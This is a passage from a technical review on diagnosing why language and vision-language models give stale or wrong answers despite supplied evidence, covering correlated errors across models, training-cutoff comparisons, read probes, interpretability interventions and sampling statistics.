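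Two HuggingFace models also agreed about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because Meta built one on the language model behind the other. Comparing a vision-language model with a model related to it in this way would reveal little about whether its prior is unusual. The tester can't always identify related models in advance. A Google model and one from the company Writer shared almost 99.9% of their errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

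Spiro (2026) found similar results in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the estimate minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers had probably appeared in training. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback or similar architectures could explain the correlation, but doesn't separate their effects.

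However, the correlation overstates how much the models' beliefs have in common. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes determine both sets of errors. If half of the events happen and each model's estimates have a variance of 0.05, two models' errors will correlate at 0.83 even when their estimates are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. The correlation of 0.77 shows that averaging the three models would remove little error, but it isn't strong evidence that they share a misconception.

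Sources of error are easier to separate when the answers are numerical estimates. In Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 open models answered 529 Fermi questions, which require estimating quantities that are hard to know exactly. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from answer to answer.

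After the researchers subtracted the average error for the question and run, the remaining errors in two answers from the same model were nearly independent, with a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. But these remaining errors were small. For the typical model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variance, so combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%.

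The models' average errors were also similar, so if one model greatly overestimated a quantity, others usually did too. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83. It was 0.60 to 0.69 with measures less affected by extreme values and after removing the models' shared tendency to pull estimates toward about one million. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

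The questions came with no document or image, so the models could not have misread any evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič still can't say whether the shared errors came from similar training text, the way the questions were written or mistakes in the answer key. They flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible mistakes, but removing them barely changed the shared error.

### Splitting shared error into parts

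Choosing models from different developers may reduce the correlation between their errors without making shared errors much rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

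$$F = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.3, the two models accept the same false claim 8.8% of the time. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.2 reduces this only to 7.2%, because independent errors would still overlap on 4% of false claims.

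The researchers tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims, using the models' written answers and probes trained to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a tester would learn more by measuring the overlap for a particular pair than by relying on the developers' names.

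Calculating $F$ requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without this knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask about each separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they have made the same error. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is called the "consistency floor", because the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

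In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% while the true rate is 10%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a "shared flip". Nobody can distinguish a shared flip from a correct judgment by looking only at the answers.

A shared stale prior would produce this kind of error. Two models that have learned only of Wolf's time in office will accept "Tom Wolf is the governor" and reject "Tom Wolf is not the governor". The floor would miss this error, but it would catch two sycophantic models that say yes to both statements. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor captured 30 to 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the set of claims.

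### What agreement on a wrong answer leaves open

Gorbett and colleagues note that two models may accept the same false claim because they share a misconception, because they misread it in the same way, or both. A simple equation shows why their agreement can't distinguish these causes. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, writes model $a$'s answer to a numerical question as

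$$Z_a = Y + c + e_a$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the error that all the models share and $e_a$ is the error specific to model $a$. The difference between two models' answers is

$$Z_a - Z_b = e_a - e_b$$

The shared error cancels out, so disagreement can't reveal its size or cause. Suppose a chart shows unemployment of 5.1%. Three models might all answer 4.0% because they learned an old figure or because they read a value from the wrong axis. In both cases the shared error $c$ is −1.1 percentage points and the models agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about groups of models that grade other models' answers. Without an outside reference or further assumptions, the grades and the disagreement between them can't reveal an error common to all the graders.

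The error that models share cancels out when their answers are compared, and it can be large. *Wrong Together* (2026) measures errors in models that simulate how users in different countries would respond to questions. The models shared 58% of the error variance. Shifting every model's answers by the same amount changed their accuracy but not their disagreement.

Gun also traced shared errors to their source. Four models read passages from 15,600 annual reports by American companies, looking for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read 220 of the reports in which all four had found no such limits, and found a qualifying limit in 16.

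In five of the 16 cases, the software that selected passages left out the relevant clause, so none of the four models saw it. In eight, the prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause, and in two, the limit was a formula that a later rule excluded. In the last case, all four models found the clause, but a page break split it and an automatic check discarded their quotations. The four models agreed on a wrong result each time, but neither a stale prior nor a misreading explains any of the 16 cases.

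The shared errors reported in Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, have more varied causes. The study tested 15 models, without web access, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

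The researchers then examined the questions that nearly every model got wrong and found that the failures had different causes. One question depended on a 2024 court ruling that they judged too recent for the models' training data. Two asked about a government resolution that the prompt should have included but didn't. In two others, the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid, and one contained an inconsistent figure.

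When models agree on an answer that is marked wrong, the grading is sometimes mistaken. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), on six of 198 science questions, four models from different families all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but formatted differently from the official ones. The other four were wrong because the models shared assumptions or rules of thumb.

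### The cutoff comparison

A tester can investigate a shared error by comparing models with knowledge cutoffs before and after a fact changed. If a stale prior causes the error, models trained before the change should give the old answer, and the error should disappear in models that have learned the new one. If misreading causes it, the error should depend on how hard the evidence is to read, regardless of the date of the training data.

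Comparing training dates alone isn't enough to show why a model ignored evidence. Suppose an older model can't read a smudged report and answers from memory, naming Wolf. A newer model that can't read it either will also answer from memory, but will correctly name Shapiro. The error depends on the training date even though neither model could read the report, so the newer model's correct answer doesn't show that the report was legible.

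Varying both the clarity of the report and the training date separates these cases, as long as the clear version is easy to read. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Older model, clear report | Older model, smudged report | Newer model, clear report | Newer model, smudged report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stale prior overrides the evidence | Wolf | Wolf | Shapiro | Shapiro |
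| The model answers from memory when it can't read the report | Shapiro | Wolf | Shapiro | Shapiro |
| The model misreads the name | Shapiro | Various wrong names | Shapiro | Various wrong names |

The older model's answer to the clear report is the most informative result. If the model still answers "Wolf", poor legibility is an unlikely explanation. Comparing it with the newer model then helps show that the answer depends on what a model has learned, not on something in the report that would mislead any reader.

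Newer models also tend to read better, follow instructions more closely and have more parameters, and any of these could reduce errors. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, newer models disagreed less about the same transcripts, even though the task required no knowledge of recent events.

A tester can control for general improvement by using facts that changed at different times. For example, the tester could give two models clear reports about new officeholders and count how often each model names the former officeholder.

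| When the officeholder changed | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Before both cutoffs | 2% | 1% |
| Between the two cutoffs | 35% | 2% |
| After both cutoffs | 36% | 25% |

For changes between the cutoffs, the newer model gives the old name 33 percentage points less often. It also gives the old name 11 points less often for changes after both cutoffs, when neither model could have learned the new name in training. That 11-point improvement can't come from newer knowledge, so it probably reflects better reading or more willingness to accept the report. Subtracting it leaves a 22-point difference associated with the training date. If misreading caused the errors, each model's error rate would be about the same in all three rows, provided the reports were equally hard to read.

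### What dated models have shown

No published study appears to have run this full comparison, but several have asked models with different cutoffs questions without supplying evidence. In Elbadry and colleagues' study of six models, Llama-2 had the earliest cutoff and gave the most outdated answers. This fits the prediction, but an earlier cutoff also leaves more years for facts to change. Llama-2 also made up the most answers, which suggests that it was a weaker model in general.

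A cleaner comparison would use models that differ only in the dates of their training text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) comes close with two series of small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. The researchers trained a starting model on older text, then continued with newer text and saved a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The architecture stays the same within a series, but the versions differ in more than date. Later versions have seen more text, and from 2013 the training data includes pages collected from across the web. Scores on language tests also vary from year to year.

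*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests whether such models lack knowledge from after their training cutoffs. The prompt was a list of American presidents with the most recent name missing. Versions of ChronoGPT with early cutoffs named none of the presidents elected later. Other models also failed after their cutoffs, but they didn't always give the last president they knew. GPT-2 correctly named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016, then answered "George W." for both 2020 and 2024. A larger version named James Mattis, a former defense secretary, for 2024. The list format may discourage a model from repeating the last name, but the result shows that a model with outdated knowledge can give scattered answers as well as stale ones.

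Models this small may also be too weak for a demanding reading test. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports dated models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, that approach the performance of strong open models trained without date limits. The researchers built them for economics and finance, where knowledge of later events can spoil a test of past predictions. They would also suit a comparison of how models with different cutoff dates respond to documents.

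Errors may also persist in models trained after a change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on places affected by Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. For one group of units that the reform had merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100% of cases when the prompt contained no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6 to 70% of cases. Adding a post-reform date to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, lowered this range to between 0 and 38%. The study found that many models had learned about the reform but still used the old map by default, possibly because far more text describes the old map.

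A stale prior may fade over several generations of models instead of vanishing at the first training cutoff after the change. If a newer model still gives the old answer without evidence, it belongs with the older models in the comparison, whatever its official cutoff. The tester should group models by the answers they give without evidence and use the cutoff dates to check whether the pattern makes sense.

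### Finding out when training data ends

Training cutoffs are often uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates them by looking for event dates at which a model's knowledge changes. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer gave a cutoff of January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the test found changes at February 2023 and December 2024. A model with two such dates may have little knowledge of events between them, even though those events fall before its official cutoff.

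Some developers don't publish an exact cutoff date. Elbadry and colleagues used June 2024 for Qwen2.5, but *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) notes that the family's official documentation doesn't specify one. A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example where the real cutoff may be a few months later than the official one, and recommends using the model's release date as a strict upper limit. Even that limit can fail if the developer later adds newer facts to the system prompt. For a cutoff comparison, the safest choice is a fact that changed after the older model's release and well before the newer model's estimated cutoff.

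With hosted models, the tester also has to make sure the model doesn't change during the test. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 for its cutoff every day through a chat interface. The model answered January 2026 on 23 days and the end of August 2026 on six. On those six days it also wrote longer comments and gave lower scores, which suggests that the service was using a different model or configuration under the same name. Testers can avoid this problem by using open models with downloaded weights. For a hosted model, the tester should request a dated version if the developer offers one, and record when each answer was collected.

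## Checking whether the model read the evidence

The comparisons so far use only a model's final answers, which often don't show why a response is stale. Three other checks don't depend on the spread of answers. The tester can ask the model separately about the facts in the evidence, examine its internal activity, or change the prior or the evidence and see which change corrects the answer.

### Asking about the facts

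A read probe is a short question about one fact in the evidence. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, applied read probes to AI agents that answer questions from a record of earlier tasks (screenshots, photographs and text). They dropped questions that a model answered correctly without the record, then kept only those that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged answerable from the record.

For each remaining question, GPT-6 Luna listed up to four facts that the answer depended on and wrote a probe for each. A probe had an answer of one to eight words and required no counting or comparison. The first drafts included locations such as "Memory 3", so GPT-6 Luna rewrote them to describe the target by its content. The small model Qwen3-VL-4B then answered the probes and the original question separately, with the same record in its input. It passed the reading test only if it got every probe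 right. The table shows the range of results across four ways of assembling the record.

| Reading test | Original question wrong | Original question right |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28.9–32.2% ("use failure") | The remainder |
| Failed | 20.9–21.9% ("read failure") | 8.1–10.2% |

By these figures, the model got the original question wrong about 70% of the time when it failed the reading test and about 44% of the time when it passed. The probes clearly measure something relevant, but a model can pass them and still answer the original question wrong.

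Faulty reasoning is a likelier cause of most use failures than a stale prior, because these questions concerned an agent's own history, about which the model had little or nothing to remember from training. Grading may inflate the number of use failures, since an answer to the original question needed a full score to count as right, while a score of 0.75 was enough on a probe about an image. The count could also be too low. When one of the researchers checked 76 probes by hand, an estimated 15% asked about facts that the answer didn't need, and a model that missed such a fact still failed the reading test.

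To identify a stale prior, the tester also needs to know which answer the model learned in training. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) measured this for idioms. A prompt might describe a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, continue with up to 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and end with a sentence in which Riley "spilled the beans". The model had to choose between a revealed secret and beans on the floor. Separate prompts asked it to identify the opening scene and to interpret the sentence with the scene removed.

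The most useful cases are those where the model's usual reading conflicted with the scene. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the scene in 98.9% of 175 such cases, but let the scene override its usual reading in only 80.6%. It kept its usual reading in the other 34 cases, and in 33 of those it had correctly identified the scene when asked. Three of the eight models tested, Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, made no errors of this kind.

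A habit of interpretation differs from an outdated fact, but it competes with the evidence in the same way. The study's answer format is a more serious limit. It allows only two options, so every wrong answer in a conflict case matches the usual reading.

### How read probes can mislead

Asking about a fact suggests to the model that the fact matters, so the model may notice it when probed even if it overlooked it when answering the original question. He et al. checked for this by putting both questions in one prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro then identified every scene but still misinterpreted 8 to 10% of the sentences, so separate prompts can't explain the whole gap.

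A probe can also correct the failure it is meant to detect. *See, Think, Use* (2026) asks vision-language models to draw a box around each relevant object. The models' answers generally followed what they had perceived, except on images that contradicted a common prior. On those images, asking a model to locate the objects before answering corrected its errors when its boxes were right. A tester should therefore ask the probes and the original question in separate conversations.

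Yes-or-no probes are especially unreliable. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a missing word in a caption, such as the name of the game some women are playing on a beach. In the picture, the women play soccer and the men play volleyball, but the caption alone suggests volleyball. The researchers took captions that a model completed wrongly without the picture, and compared cases where the picture corrected the answer with cases where the model repeated its mistake. The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B correctly answered three kinds of question about the picture.

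| Question | Correct answer | Repeated the wrong word | Corrected by the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone playing soccer? | Yes | 92.9% | 98.7% |
| Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? | Yes | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? | No | 16.1% | 59.8% |

If the tester had asked only the first two kinds of question, the model would seem to have read the picture well even when it repeated the wrong word. A model that says yes to everything would also pass those questions, so the precautions against sycophancy apply to read probes too.

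### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to a model's weights can look for the evidence in the model's internal activity. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In the blue-banana study, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues examined these states in ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors.

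For each object, the researchers measured how far the hidden states for the altered picture were from those for an ordinary one. If the models had not registered the blue, this distance would have been smaller when they answered "yellow". But the average distance for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong ones, and in six of the ten models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also trained simple classifiers called linear probes to identify the color from the hidden states. The probes worked well from a tenth of the way through each model, with an AUROC above 0.86, and were about equally confident for correct and wrong answers.

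Across the seven smaller models, the share of successes correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the two answers' scores at the final layer, but at only 0.198 with the strength of encoding, measured by the distance between hidden states. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because a success here means that the color in the picture has the higher score at the final layer, so the gap and the outcome measure nearly the same thing. Typical distances also differed between models by a factor of up to 47, for reasons that may be unrelated to how well the models encode color. The comparisons within each model are more convincing, and they suggest that most failures were not caused by missing color information.

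The study counts failures in two ways. By the scores at the final layer, InternVL2 failed on 43% of the pictures, but in a later experiment on 293 of the pictures, its accuracy was 83.6% before any intervention. Some of the "failures" in the comparison of hidden states may therefore not have been wrong answers.

The researchers then tested cause and effect with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on a picture of a yellow banana, saved its hidden states at one layer and inserted them while the model processed the blue one. This changed the answer from the color in the picture to the usual color for 60 to 84% of 100 pictures in each of nine models. Nearly all of the effect in most models came from the states of the image tokens, and almost none came from those of the text tokens. Replacing only the last token's state, a standard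 method for text-only models, changed at most 1% of answers.

The answer therefore depends on what the image states contain at that layer. But the experiment doesn't explain the failures, because it changed correct answers. The inserted states represented a yellow banana, so "yellow" was then a reasonable answer.

Steering comes closer to testing the failures. The researchers took the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures and added it to the model's states during a new run, to strengthen the signal for the unusual color. At the best layer for each model, this corrected 6 of about 41 errors and introduced 2 new ones in the first model, corrected 16 of 48 and introduced 6 in the second, and corrected 11 of 34 and introduced 1 in the third. A more selective method raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points. If the models had registered the color and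 only needed a stronger signal to report it, one might expect a larger effect, although using the same direction for every picture is a crude method.

### Why decodable information may not be usable

A linear probe learns from labeled examples which numbers in a hidden state reveal the color. The rest of the model may not use those numbers at all. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and is $(1, 3)$ for the blue banana and $(-1, 3)$ for a yellow one. A probe can identify the color perfectly from $h_1$. Now suppose later layers compute

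$$\text{score of "yellow"} - \text{score of "blue"} = h_2 - k\,h_1$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the color affects the answer.

| $k$ | Gap for the blue banana | Gap for the yellow banana | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | The color has no effect on the answer |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | The color has an effect, but the prior outweighs it |
| 5 | −2 | 8 | The model usually reports both colors correctly |

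The probe works equally well in all three cases, but the evidence competes with the prior only when $k = 1$. When $k = 0$, the information never reaches the answer, so weakening the prior would not make the model respond to the picture. Repeated samples can distinguish these two cases. At a temperature of 1, a model with $k = 1$ answers "blue" 12% of the time for the blue banana and 2% of the time for the yellow one. With $k = 0$, it answers "blue" 5% of the time for both.

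*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) similarly distinguishes cases where the model fails to perceive the evidence, cases where it encodes information that is disconnected from its answer, and cases where its priors override the evidence. In three vision-language models, the middle layers encoded correct answers that the models didn't give. But when the researchers patched whole layers, they found no sign that this encoding influenced the output. The only causal pathway they found was one small component of InternVL3, which had no counterpart in the other two models. This challenges the conclusion that the blue-banana models "already see". Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also found that the evidence could be decoded from intermediate layers but had little effect on the answer until the final layers.

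Probes can also help locate where information gets lost. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes training probes on both the image encoder and the language model to find out whether the encoder missed a data point's position or the language model failed to extract it. The researchers tested each probe on combinations of coordinates absent from its training images, so it couldn't succeed by memorization. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that flowchart details could be decoded from the encoder and survived in the language model's image tokens.

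Comparing a probe's accuracy with how often a model's answers change can overstate how much evidence the model registered but didn't use. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image barely affected Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on six models' image encoders could tell altered images from clean ones with 72 to 79% accuracy. The paper reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between this accuracy and the share of answers that changed. But a probe that guessed would be right half the time, so the gap would be 0.5 even if the encoder had registered nothing and the answers never changed. Detecting that an image has changed is also easier than reading the detail needed to answer the question.

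### Changing the prior or the evidence

An intervention tests more directly what limits the model. For example, the earlier two models both answered "yellow" in 91% of samples, but one had a firm prior (1,000 to 1 for "yellow") and a clear photograph (100 to 1 for "blue"), while the other had a weaker prior (20 to 1) and a blurred photograph (2 to 1). The table shows how often each would answer "blue" after different changes.

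| Change | Firm prior, clear photograph | Weaker prior, blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% |
| Make the prior 20 times weaker | 67% | 67% |
| Remove the prior | 99% | 67% |
| Use a photograph that favors "blue" by 100 to 1 | 9% | 83% |

Weakening the prior by the same factor helps both models equally, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model read the photograph clearly. Removing the prior is more informative, because the remaining errors come from reading. A tester can approximate this by asking about a plain patch of the same blue, or about the governor of an invented province. Making the evidence clearer also distinguishes the two models, because it helps only the one that had trouble reading.

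Fang and colleagues weakened the prior by rewriting captions while keeping the picture the same. They measured its strength from the probabilities that the model gave to two words without the picture:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{wrong guess})}{P(\text{wrong guess}) + P(\text{correct word})}$$

In one pair of captions, a woman held a mushroom "up to" a girl in the first and "in front of" her in the second. The researchers kept only rewrites that weakened the prior, conveyed the same information about the picture and left the model's answers to the visual questions correct. They collected 100 pairs for each of five models and found that a weaker prior could change the word the model chose. The results don't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected the pairs to show that they exist. The new wording may also have affected the answer in other ways.

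In a larger experiment, described in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock. The models often answered "2". The researchers then added pictures of other animals to the prompt, along with the correct counts. They reasoned that a few examples could redirect a model that was already able to count legs, but couldn't teach a model to count them.

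With 16 examples, accuracy on pictures that contradicted a prior rose by 27.2 percentage points for Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1 points for the 32B version, averaged over counting and four other tasks. On ordinary pictures, accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the 235B model and fell by 1.6 points for the 32B model. Wang and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the examples did more than teach the answer format. However, accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its ceiling, so it had little room to rise. The examples were also balanced between ordinary and altered pictures where possible, which may have led the model to expect altered ones.

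A second intervention avoids these problems. The researchers blocked the parts of the model's image representation that corresponded to the prior, such as those that decoded to "peacock". This raised the 32B model's accuracy by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on color, without any worked examples. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less on all five tasks. At least some of these errors came from a prior that competed with evidence the model could use.

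The opposite intervention keeps the question the same and makes the evidence easier to read. When Kim and colleagues replaced the images in an agent's record with accurate reference captions, the accuracy of all three models they tested rose by more than 20 points, and that of GPT-5-mini rose from 70.2% to 91.6%. But captions also select details, which can make the reasoning easier or even give away the answer. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) avoids giving away the answer by having a stronger model describe the image without seeing the question, but such a description may omit relevant details. When GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-VL-4B wrote the captions for Kim and colleagues, only 61 to 67% of the records still contained enough information, and accuracy fell.

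Clarifying the evidence can also change how one interprets a "use" failure. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) tested systems that answer questions about a user from past conversations. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple search program failed to find the right conversation for only 7.0%. For 73.3%, it found the conversation but the system under test had still answered wrongly, which the researchers describe as a failure to use evidence. When they supplied the relevant facts directly, 80 to 84% of such wrong answers became correct in each of 13 systems. A stale prior therefore probably didn't cause most of these failures. It seems more likely that the systems hadn't picked out the relevant sentence, which would be closer to noisy reading as defined here.

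### When an intervention changes nothing

If an intervention doesn't repair the answer, the tester can't immediately rule out the cause it targeted. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) point out that several cues often support the same answer, so removing one may have no effect even if the model normally uses it. For example, deleting the new governor's name from a headline does little if the name also appears in the text. They recommend questions that no single cue can settle, such as how large an object in a photograph is. When they hid everything in the photograph except an object other than the one asked about, accuracy fell clearly in 8 of 12 models, which shows that these models used the object's identity.

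Clearer evidence may also fail to help because the model doesn't know what to do with it. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. The right response was to list the possibilities or ask which car the user meant. With the objects marked in the pictures, four of five models responded appropriately at most 10% of the time on the main set. Adding instructions to inspect, judge and then decide raised their rates to between 87% and 91%. Neither a stale prior nor noisy reading explains these errors, but a tester who had tried only clearer pictures might have blamed a prior.

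### Evidence that some failures are perceptual

The blue-banana study used conspicuous colors, so its results may not extend to fine detail. Its size results were also less reliable than its color results. When the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, the models' answers agreed with their earlier ones only 48 to 54% of the time, which suggests the models were partly reacting to keywords.

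In other studies, models often fail because they misread the evidence. On a larger set of questions, Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 94.1% of probes about text but only 60.9% of probes about images. *Lost in Perception* reports that accurate captions fixed a substantial share of failures on physics and geometry problems, but not all. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests how models learn visual concepts from a few examples, and compares the benefit of correct perception with that of perfect reasoning. Reasoning was the larger obstacle for many of its 16 models. But perception was the larger obstacle for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.849 when given a correct list of what the images showed, and 0.793 when a program reasoned perfectly from the model's own readings.

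Even the studies that emphasize priors contain such evidence. Fang and colleagues report the relevant comparison for four models. When these models repeated a wrong word, they also did 6 to 14 points worse at judging whether the correct activity or object was in the picture. When a model answered every visual question about a picture correctly, it completed the caption correctly at least 90% of the time, even with a very strong prior. A prior that overrides a thorough, correct reading may therefore be fairly rare in this task.

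Wang and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when an animal had four or five legs. They also tested pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no prior about animals could interfere. Examples didn't reliably help with the shapes, and for some numbers they made accuracy worse. On ordinary animals, the examples lowered the larger models' counting accuracy by 6 to 7 points. One explanation is that these models had been relying on the usual number of legs to make up for poor counting, so weakening that prior exposed their reading errors.

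### None of these studies validated spread

To validate spread as a diagnostic, researchers would have to establish the cause of each failure independently, then check whether spread differs by cause. None of the main studies described here reports that comparison. Dai and colleagues and He and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which selects the model's most likely output. Kim and colleagues also used the most likely answer when they separated failures to read the evidence from failures to use it.

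Three studies collected some repeated answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about each of 100 pictures in eight wordings and found that the same color won every time for 81.7% of the pictures, but they used this to check the effect of wording, not to compare causes. Wang and colleagues tested each question with ten sets of worked examples and drew one answer per set. They report how much overall accuracy varied between sets, not how much the answers to each picture varied. Kim and colleagues measured how often at least one of several samples was correct, but broke the results down by type of question instead of type of failure. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, assigned stale and scattered labels but did not independently check what the model had read.

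These studies therefore leave the link between spread and cause unvalidated. A direct test could sort conflict questions by whether the model passes read probes, then draw 50 samples for each question and compare the groups. If noisy reading scatters answers and a stale prior repeats them, wrong answers should vary more when the model fails the probes than when it passes them but still gives its learned answer. The test would also need to sample each probe repeatedly, because getting the same wrong answer every time would reveal a misreading shared across samples.

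## A worked diagnosis with numbers

Items A to D are four invented failures that illustrate the procedure. In each, a different model receives a scanned report that Josh Shapiro has become governor of Pennsylvania and has to name the governor. The report is true, doesn't mention Tom Wolf, and is legible to people. Without it, every model names Wolf in 20 out of 20 samples, so Wolf is the learned answer and the starting spread is zero. The tester then draws 20 samples with the report, each in a new conversation.

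| Item | Answers with the report | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wolf 20 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Shapiro 7, Shapira 3, Shepard 3, Wolf 2, Shaw 2, Sharpe 2, Sherman 1 | 2.56 | 0.12 |
| C | Shapira 20 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Wolf 11, Shapiro 9 | 0.99 | 1 |

Going by entropy alone, a tester would give A and C the same diagnosis and might treat D as a milder case of B. The last column, which Althoubi calls the collision index, separates B from D. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them are answer $a$, the index is

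$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Item B has 13 wrong answers, so the index is 18/156, or 0.12. In D, all 11 wrong answers are the same.

The index may depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When Althoubi turned on Qwen3's reasoning, the index rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of math problems. A reasoning model that misreads a report may therefore repeat one wrong name, as in C, instead of giving several, as in B. This is an extrapolation, because Althoubi's questions included no evidence to misread.

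### What 20 samples can't rule out

Twenty identical answers don't prove that the model always gives that answer. If it deviates with probability $r$, all 20 samples agree with probability $(1-r)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139$$

The model in A could therefore give another answer about 14% of the time. If that answer were always Shapiro, the true entropy would be 0.58 bits instead of zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation, $3/n$, but recommends it only for more than 30 cases. Lowering the 14% bound to 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, a figure that also appears in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

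The bound assumes that the samples are independent and that the tester chose their number in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that a tester who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different method. One such method, the stopping rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, needs at least 53 samples to certify the most common answer at a 5% error rate, even if all the samples agree.

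Small samples also make entropy too low on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but two tosses match half the time and then give an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 0.5. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that this bias is downward for any distribution. The Miller–Madow correction, described in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008), adds

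$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

where $K$ is the number of different answers observed and $N$ is the number of samples. For B this is 6/40, or 0.15. The formula uses natural logarithms, so dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to 0.22 bits and raises the estimate from 2.56 to 2.78. The standard error from sampling is about 0.19 bits, nearly as large as the correction.

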